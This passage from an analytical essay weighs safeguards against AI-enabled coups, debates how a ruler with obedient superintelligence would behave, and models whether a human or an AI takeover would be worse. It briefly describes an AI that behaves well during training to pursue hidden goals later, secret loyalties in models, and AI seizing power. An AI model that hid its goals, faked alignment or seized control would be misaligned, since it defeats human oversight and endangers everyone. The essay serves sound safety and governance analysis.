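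### Which restraints could safeguards restore?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to include a ban on helping with coups in the rules they train AI to follow, to test models for secret loyalties, and to share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups. They also want armies to buy AI from more than one supplier, so that no single person directs enough of it to seize power. The table lists these proposals alongside others that follow from the evidence on delegation, flattery and economic dependence.

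| Safeguard | Restraint it could restore | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses to help with coups | Soldiers who will not fire | Whoever controls training can undo it |
| Tests for secret loyalties | Officials who discover a plot | A loyalty that rarely shows is hard to find |
| Several suppliers of military AI | Generals who must agree with each other | All of them may obey the same president |
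| Outside evaluators, and protection for staff who talk to them | Officials who leak | The company may control what evaluators see |
| Orders that spell out what the AI should do, with a permanent record | Subordinates who ask for an order in writing | Courts must be free to use the record |
| Tests for flattery | Advisers who disagree | Leaders may prefer to be flattered |
| Wide ownership of AI companies | Taxpayers who can withhold money | A strong enough government can seize the shares |

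Taxpayers have leverage over a government because it needs their money. If people lived instead on government payments from the profits of AI, they would lose that leverage and depend on the government. Wide ownership of shares in AI would restore some of that leverage, but only while courts protected people's property.

Most of these safeguards need people who can act without the ruler's permission. Training an AI to refuse illegal orders is little use if the person giving the orders can retrain it. If changing the model required agreement from the company, a court and an independent evaluator, a would-be dictator would need to win over all three. That requirement would also slow legitimate changes, including urgent repairs to a faulty model, so the rules would have to allow for emergencies without letting the ruler decide what counts as one.

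The people who could insist on such rules may lose the power to do so. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. They used the threat to protect a leader, but staff could also use it to demand outside evaluators or limits on a leader's authority. The threat works only while the company needs its staff, so it weakens as AI takes over research jobs.

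## Would secure control of AI make a person better or worse?

A ruler with obedient AI might have nothing to fear from other people, because AI could replace the soldiers and officials who could refuse bad orders. In 2026, two users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, debated how such a ruler would treat everyone else if the AI were superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human at almost everything. Seth Herd argued that most people would rule well if nobody could threaten them. The other user, cousin_it, expected the ruler's subjects to suffer. They exchanged private drafts for about a month and still disagreed when they published their final statements.

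Neither Herd nor cousin_it wants anyone to have this power. Both would rather that nobody built superintelligence, or that its makers gave it good values of its own. If neither happens, Herd would prefer to leave obedient superintelligence with one person or a small group, while cousin_it would prefer to spread powerful AI widely.

### Fear, greed and ignorance

Monarchs who lost power often risked torture and death for themselves and their families. Herd thinks this danger and the rivalry behind it explain why power has usually made rulers worse. An obedient superintelligence with no rival would remove both. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), the long version of his case, he argues that "secure power probably purifies", meaning that a ruler who no longer has to compete would develop clearer and more consistent values. That would be good for everyone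 else if the ruler began with more kindness than cruelty, and terrible if not. Herd thinks almost everybody begins with more kindness.

Herd also blames greed. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo because he wanted its rubber. Russian nobles kept serfs because they would have been poorer without them, and some of the worst abuses seem to have come from nobles facing ruin. A ruler whose AI could produce anything would gain nothing by treating people this way. Herd says he learned everything he knows about this period of serfdom from AI models, so the serfdom example is weak evidence for his argument.

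Other rulers did harm through ignorance, and an honest AI adviser could have warned them. A Soviet regional party chief assured Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years. Herd thinks that famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, although the ratio depends on how we count deaths that rulers foresaw and accepted.

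The ruler Herd imagines would also have centuries to reflect. Critics would call him a tyrant, and he would probably ask his AI whether they had a point. He could order it to flatter him, but Herd thinks he would remember giving that order, whereas people usually deceive themselves without noticing. Herd expects most people in this position to end up wanting others to be free and happy, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects.

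For the people most likely to gain control, Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99% and the chance of a very bad one at 1% to 10%. The very bad outcomes, which could be permanent, come mainly from rulers with far more sadism than empathy, who would not improve however secure they were. These numbers are his own judgement, and he says he is very uncertain and has found almost no earlier analysis.

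Herd thinks a small group would probably be safer than one person, because its members could average out their wishes. Suppose each of five people independently has a 5% chance of being a sadist. The chance that sadists form a majority is about 0.1%. But the chance that the group includes at least one is 23%, so the group is safer only if no member can take control alone. Herd sets a similar condition, that the AI must prevent members from gaining by power struggles. People who seize power together also tend to choose partners like themselves, so the independence assumption is optimistic.

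### Belgians and Congolese

cousin_it also discusses Leopold, but compares how he treated two peoples at the same time. Leopold was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese. His character was the same in both cases, so cousin_it concludes that abuse depends mostly on how much more power the ruler has than his subjects. Herd can reply that Leopold wanted rubber from the Congo and not from Belgium. But Leopold could take it by force only because the Congolese had so little power over him.

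cousin_it doubts that people would be any safer under a ruler whose superintelligence made their labour unnecessary, and gives the example of the early United States, which had little need of Native Americans and drove them off their land. Herd answers that the settlers wanted the land, whereas the ruler he imagines would have plenty of everything. cousin_it replies that even a ruler this rich could create new favourites, or keep some people and discard the rest, and nobody could stop him.

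Even a ruler who meant well could impose his beliefs on everyone. cousin_it cites conversion therapy for gay people and the Soviet attempt to create a new kind of human being. He doubts that a wise AI would prevent this, because rulers choose advisers who agree with them. As an example, he points to the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on it. A ruler surrounded by agreement might gradually come to see other people as less important or less real.

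With several rulers, cousin_it expects things to get worse, because resources spent on ordinary people are not available for competing, so the rulers who care least about them would tend to win. Herd thinks even 1% of a rapidly growing economy would make people better off than they have ever been. In Tullock's model of contests, ten identical rivals use up 90% of the prize however large it is, so growth alone would not end the competition. The remaining 10% could still be enormous, but it goes to the rivals, who decide whether to share any of it with their subjects.

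According to cousin_it, spreading power out has usually helped the people it affected. Under British rule, famines killed many millions of Indians, and he says such famines ended with independence. That history is better evidence for making rulers answer to the public than for giving everyone powerful AI. He expects people to use AI to defend against attackers who have it. If somebody designs a virus at home, someone else's AI can find a cure, and a police drone can shoot down an assassin's drone.

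Herd compares this kind of AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. He thinks widely available superintelligence would be safe only if defence beat attack for every weapon anyone might invent. If defence had an independent 95% chance of beating each of 20 weapons, it would have a 36% chance of beating all of them. Preventing people from building such weapons might require constant surveillance of everyone, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that cousin_it wants to avoid.

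### How much would the ruler have to care?

The cooperation inequality, *qV* + *ab* ≥ *c*, helps to show what Herd and cousin_it disagree about. A secure ruler faces no penalty, so he helps only if *ab* is at least *c*. In the earlier example, where *b* was 30 and *c* was 10, the weight he put on others, *a*, had to be at least a third. But superintelligence also reduces *c*, what he gives up by helping. If *c* falls to 0.3, a weight of 0.01 is enough. This is why Herd thinks a good ruler would need a weight only just above zero.

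Harming people would also become easier. Suppose that a ruler gives the welfare of most of his subjects a weight of 0.01 and that of a minority he hates a weight of −0.01, and that he can raise or lower anyone's welfare by 30. Helping a member of the majority or harming a member of the minority is then worth 0.3 to him. If each act requires a sacrifice he values at 10, he leaves everyone alone. If AI reduces that sacrifice to 0.2, he enriches the majority and torments the minority.

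Herd tends to speak of a person's overall balance of empathy and sadism, but this ruler's empathy could easily outweigh his sadism if the minority were small. In an earlier discussion with Herd under *alignment to evil*, another user argued that the balance hardly matters, because people feel empathy for those inside their moral circle and can be sadistic towards those outside it. That seems right and fits Leopold's record, so a ruler's kindness to friends, children and pets is weak evidence of how he would treat his enemies.

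The same discussion mentions a survey in which about a tenth of people said they wanted to create a hell with eternal suffering. One user suspected they were joking, but the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, and their strictest count included only those who also chose "forever" as the duration and said that at least 1% of people deserved it. Between 10% and 14% of American respondents and between 16% and 19% of Chinese respondents consistently supported eternal punishment. Many might recoil if they could actually order it, but the figures suggest that more than a few sadists wish to make some people suffer.

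The sacrifice involved in helping may not fall to zero either. A commenter on Davidson's argument about takeovers, discussed below, pointed out that people feel they need more as they get richer. Air conditioning in a hot country was unimaginable 200 years ago and is now a basic need. He suggested that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so more is always better but each extra dollar matters less. On that assumption, giving away 1% of a fortune reduces satisfaction by the same amount at any level of wealth. A fixed gift reduces it less as wealth grows, because $1 billion is 1% of a $100 billion fortune but only 0.001% of $100 trillion. Herd's argument therefore works better for keeping everyone comfortable than for giving them a fair share.

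### Were fear and greed really to blame?

A commenter on *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* compared Herd's argument to saying that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". He also rejected Herd's distinction between sadism and greed. He argued that most people have sexual desires and could steal from someone weaker almost every day, but they don't rape or steal. In his view, hurting others for a small gain is what makes someone evil, so the gain is no defence. Herd replied that the ruler he had in mind would have no profit left to make.

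That answers the worry about theft, but the commenter's examples also show that the old abuses required low concern for others. In the inequality, the serf owners had a small *a*. Herd accepts this, but argues that a small positive *a* is enough for his ruler. He and the commenter therefore disagree about whether someone who would once have ruined a family for a little money can be trusted to take the trouble to help it when he has nothing to gain.

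Evidence from dictatorships counts against Herd without refuting him. In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues used a new measure of how far a dictator holds power personally instead of sharing it with a party or an army. They found that repression rises as power becomes more personal. If rivalry were the main cause of cruelty, a dictator who had overcome the rivals around him should repress less. However, a dictator who sidelines his allies also makes enemies. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya escaped most constraints for decades and was still killed by rebels. Dictators who hold power personally may repress more because they have more to fear.

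*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a related problem, in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Its examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. In such cases the leader miscalculated, and subordinates who knew better had no chance to stop him. This supports Herd's view that bad information causes much of the harm. But it also suggests that rulers help create their own ignorance, and that an AI that correctly predicts a disaster can't prevent it if it can only advise.

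Some rulers have also killed for a cause. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts ideological fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. It defines fanatics by their certainty, their division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and their willingness to use any means. War and fear also contributed to many of these atrocities, so the count does not show how much fanaticism contributed on its own. But a fanatic who became safe and rich would still hate his enemies, because he hates them for what they are or believe. A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* distinguishes fanatics from "pure conquerors", who want power but would in principle be open to reflection and compromise. Herd's argument is much more plausible for conquerors than for fanatics.

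### Would a safe ruler become wiser?

Herd expects safety and honest advice to improve people, but one critic thinks extreme comfort would make them complacent. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and work hard to improve themselves only when they can no longer distract themselves. Superintelligence could provide endless distraction. The critic imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks an AI for and never faces a difficulty unless he requests one. Nobody would expect him to grow up well, and an adult ruler in his position might also turn out badly.

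An adult has more experience to draw on than a child, and some comfortable people work hard to understand others. The evidence on wealth also mildly supports Herd, since poor Dutch households returned more misdelivered letters soon after payday. But that is an effect of having enough money for the week, and it does not suggest that every further increase in comfort makes people better.

Being safe would not end the competition for status. Another commenter pointed out that many people today face almost no physical danger but still worry about what others think of them. A ruler might therefore try to control culture so that people kept a high opinion of him. Herd called this a good point but replied that the fear of disapproval is much milder than the fear that rivals will torture your family. He added that the easiest way to win admiration is to give people what they want. A ruler who wanted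 to be worshipped could hold a weekly festival in his honour and leave people free for the rest of the week.

Whether this is enough depends on what kind of admiration the ruler wants. If he wants people to admire him freely, he has to allow them to refuse. If he only wants to see them bow, he can force them, or have his AI alter their minds. He may also want to rank above particular people, and no amount of production can satisfy two people who both want to be first. In the experiments by Maner and Mead, leaders who wanted dominance stopped harming their group once their position was secure. That supports Herd, though the leaders were secure only for the length of a group task and still had to work with the people they led.

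The ruler might also use AI to change himself. Herd's critic understood him to assume a small, constant chance each day that the ruler asks for the advice that leads to moral growth. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the ruler will almost certainly have asked within ten years. But he may first make a request that closes off that path, such as removing his capacity for guilt. If *e* is the daily chance of the good request and *w* the daily chance of the bad one, the chance that the good one comes first is

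*e* / (*e* + *w*)

With *e* at 1 in 1,000 and *w* at 2 in 1,000, this probability is one in three, and living for a million years would not raise it. Herd's argument therefore requires bad, irreversible changes to be much rarer than good ones. He expects rulers to avoid permanent commitments because these would limit their freedom, but people can also change themselves in ways whose effects they do not foresee.

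Even a ruler who changes slowly might change for the worse. In the discussion under *alignment to evil*, one user suggested that a ruler's moral circle could shrink as he grew callous from treating people like dolls. Herd agreed that nobody has thought much about this. He also accepts that leaders attract flatterers, avoid people who raise painful questions and tend to defend their bad decisions. These tendencies matter most in the first years, because a ruler could do permanent damage before long reflection brought any benefit.

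### Would an AI ruler be worse?

People who discuss human rulers often compare them with an AI that takes control for itself. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma. An AI more powerful than humanity might take over if its goals conflict with ours. Giving it the goals its makers want would replace that danger with another, because the people who control it would gain more power than any technology has given anyone before.

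Tom Davidson, one of the three researchers who wrote about AI-enabled coups, thinks a human takeover could be worse than an AI takeover. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note published by Forethought, he argues that AI systems should on average live up to human moral standards better than humans do. He reasons that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, and ordinary life often still does when nobody is watching, whereas developers can monitor an AI throughout its training and try to reward only kind and honest behaviour.

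But most humans and most AI systems might never try to take over. Davidson compares the humans who would with the AI systems that would, and both are probably worse than average. To see how this selection works, suppose that we can place everyone's values on a scale where higher is better. Human values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. AI values have a mean of 0.5, because of training, and a spread of 2, because we know less about how training will turn out. Both follow bell curves, and only those below −1 seize power. For a group with mean *m* and spread *s*, the average among those below a threshold *t* is

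*m* − *s* × *φ*(*z*)/*Φ*(*z*), where *z* = (*t* − *m*)/*s*

Here *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and *Φ* is the share of the curve below *z*.

| | Mean of all | Spread | Share who would seize power | Mean of those who would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 16% | −1.5 |
| AI systems | 0.5 | 2 | 23% | −2.2 |
| Humans who vary more | 0 | 2 | 31% | −2.3 |

AI systems are better than humans on average, but the ones that seize power are worse, because more of them lie far below the threshold. In the last row, where humans vary as much as AI systems do, this reverses. Davidson thinks humans do vary a lot, and that the people who seize power are likely to be narcissistic, callous and manipulative. Such people might also torture others out of sadism or revenge, which he thinks an AI would be much less likely to do.

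Davidson then corrects this picture by pointing out that someone who cares only about results has a reason to take over even if the results they want are good. Whether they do so depends more on their respect for laws and other people's freedom than on their long-term goals. Suppose that the same 16% of humans and 23% of AI systems seize power because they lack this restraint, and that a lack of restraint correlates at *r* with bad values. The average score for values among seizers is then −1.53*r* for humans and 0.5 − 2.66*r* for AI systems. With *r* at 1, these are the figures in the table. With *r* at .3, they are −0.46 and −0.30, so the AI seizers now have better values on average than the human ones. This is true as long as *r* is below about .44.

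Nobody knows any of these numbers, and *r* might be higher for humans than for AI. Davidson still thinks that selection makes AI takeover look worse, but he leans towards preferring it to human takeover, partly because an AI clever enough to seize power should make fewer disastrous mistakes. Like Herd, he also argues that a selfish person who already controls everything has less reason to mistreat anyone.

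Several commenters on LessWrong, where Davidson also posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, thought he was too optimistic about AI goals. Systems trained by reward often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. One system meant to identify tumours, for example, learned to identify measuring rulers instead. A capable AI with strange goals would still behave well during training, because that earns rewards and preserves its chance to pursue those goals later. Its good behaviour would then be poor evidence about its goals, as a politician's is before an election.

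Another objection was that an AI would be far more likely than a human ruler to wipe out humanity. Few people want to be alone in the world. Even a tyrant wants others to love or fear him, and survivors might one day recover their freedom. In the example, if values below −4 mean extinction or something as bad, about 5% of the AI systems that seize power fall below that line, compared with about 1 in 5,000 of the humans. One commenter replied that past conquerors needed other people, and that an unconstrained Hitler might have replaced most of humanity with AI companions he preferred. This could happen, but only if the ruler found AI company as satisfying as human company.

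Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought the answer depended on how hard it is to give AI good values. He thought Davidson was probably right if it is easy, but that if it is hard, an AI that takes over will probably have much worse goals. Hubinger expected developers to rely more on rewarding AI for completing tasks, which he thought would make it harder to instill good values. Davidson shares some of this concern, because an AI trained mostly on software and research tasks might care more about efficiency and progress than about people, and fill the future with things that have little value to us. He suggests training such systems in simulated companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers, and where human reviewers could reward kindness as well as results.

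The objections about training seem stronger than Davidson's original comparison with today's polite chatbots, because an AI with the chance to take over would have been through years of further training. But although they are reasons to fear AI takeover more, they don't make human rulers more trustworthy. Whichever kind of takeover is worse, developers who guard their models well exclude some of the worst potential rulers, because anyone who steals a powerful model has already shown a willingness to break the law for power.

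### Which earlier findings apply?

The findings about selection apply best. Herd's ruler becomes secure only after winning, so the contest would select for traits that help people win, and any improvement would have to start from a person with those traits. If rivals raced to control the first superintelligence, the winner might be among the most ruthless members of a group that already seeks power more than most people do. How someone gains control therefore matters even if Herd is right about what happens afterwards.

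Research on dependence suggests that people are more considerate towards those who have power over them. A ruler whom nobody can help or hurt would lose that reason to be considerate. But the research applies in part, because being considerate in those studies took some effort or money, and the ruler could ask his AI to do it for him.

The games with real money are a poor guide to how secure control of AI would affect a person. Bendahan's leaders were tempted by money, which a ruler with superintelligence would not need to take from anyone. He would be tempted by what only people can provide, such as obedience or worship, which no experiment described so far offered leaders. Studies of mayors and officials show what people do when elections or audits weaken, but even a mayor in his last term could still go to prison. Power-priming experiments are even less like secure control of AI. If corruption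 by power is a human adaptation, as Yudkowsky claims, a ruler's security might not prevent it, because Yudkowsky thinks gaining power triggers it.

No ruler in history has been close to the position Herd describes. Even Stalin needed soldiers and grew old, and slave owners feared revolt. None of them could alter their own minds, replace their subjects or expect to rule for a thousand years.

People's power over animals is a closer comparison in one respect, because animals cannot vote, strike or rebel. Herd points out that most people treat their pets well. Many of these people also eat meat from factory farms, including some who could easily afford to pay for better conditions. They bear the animals no ill will, but their concern is too small to change what they buy. A ruler with a similar concern for people could improve their lives with a single instruction, but only if he thought to give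 it.
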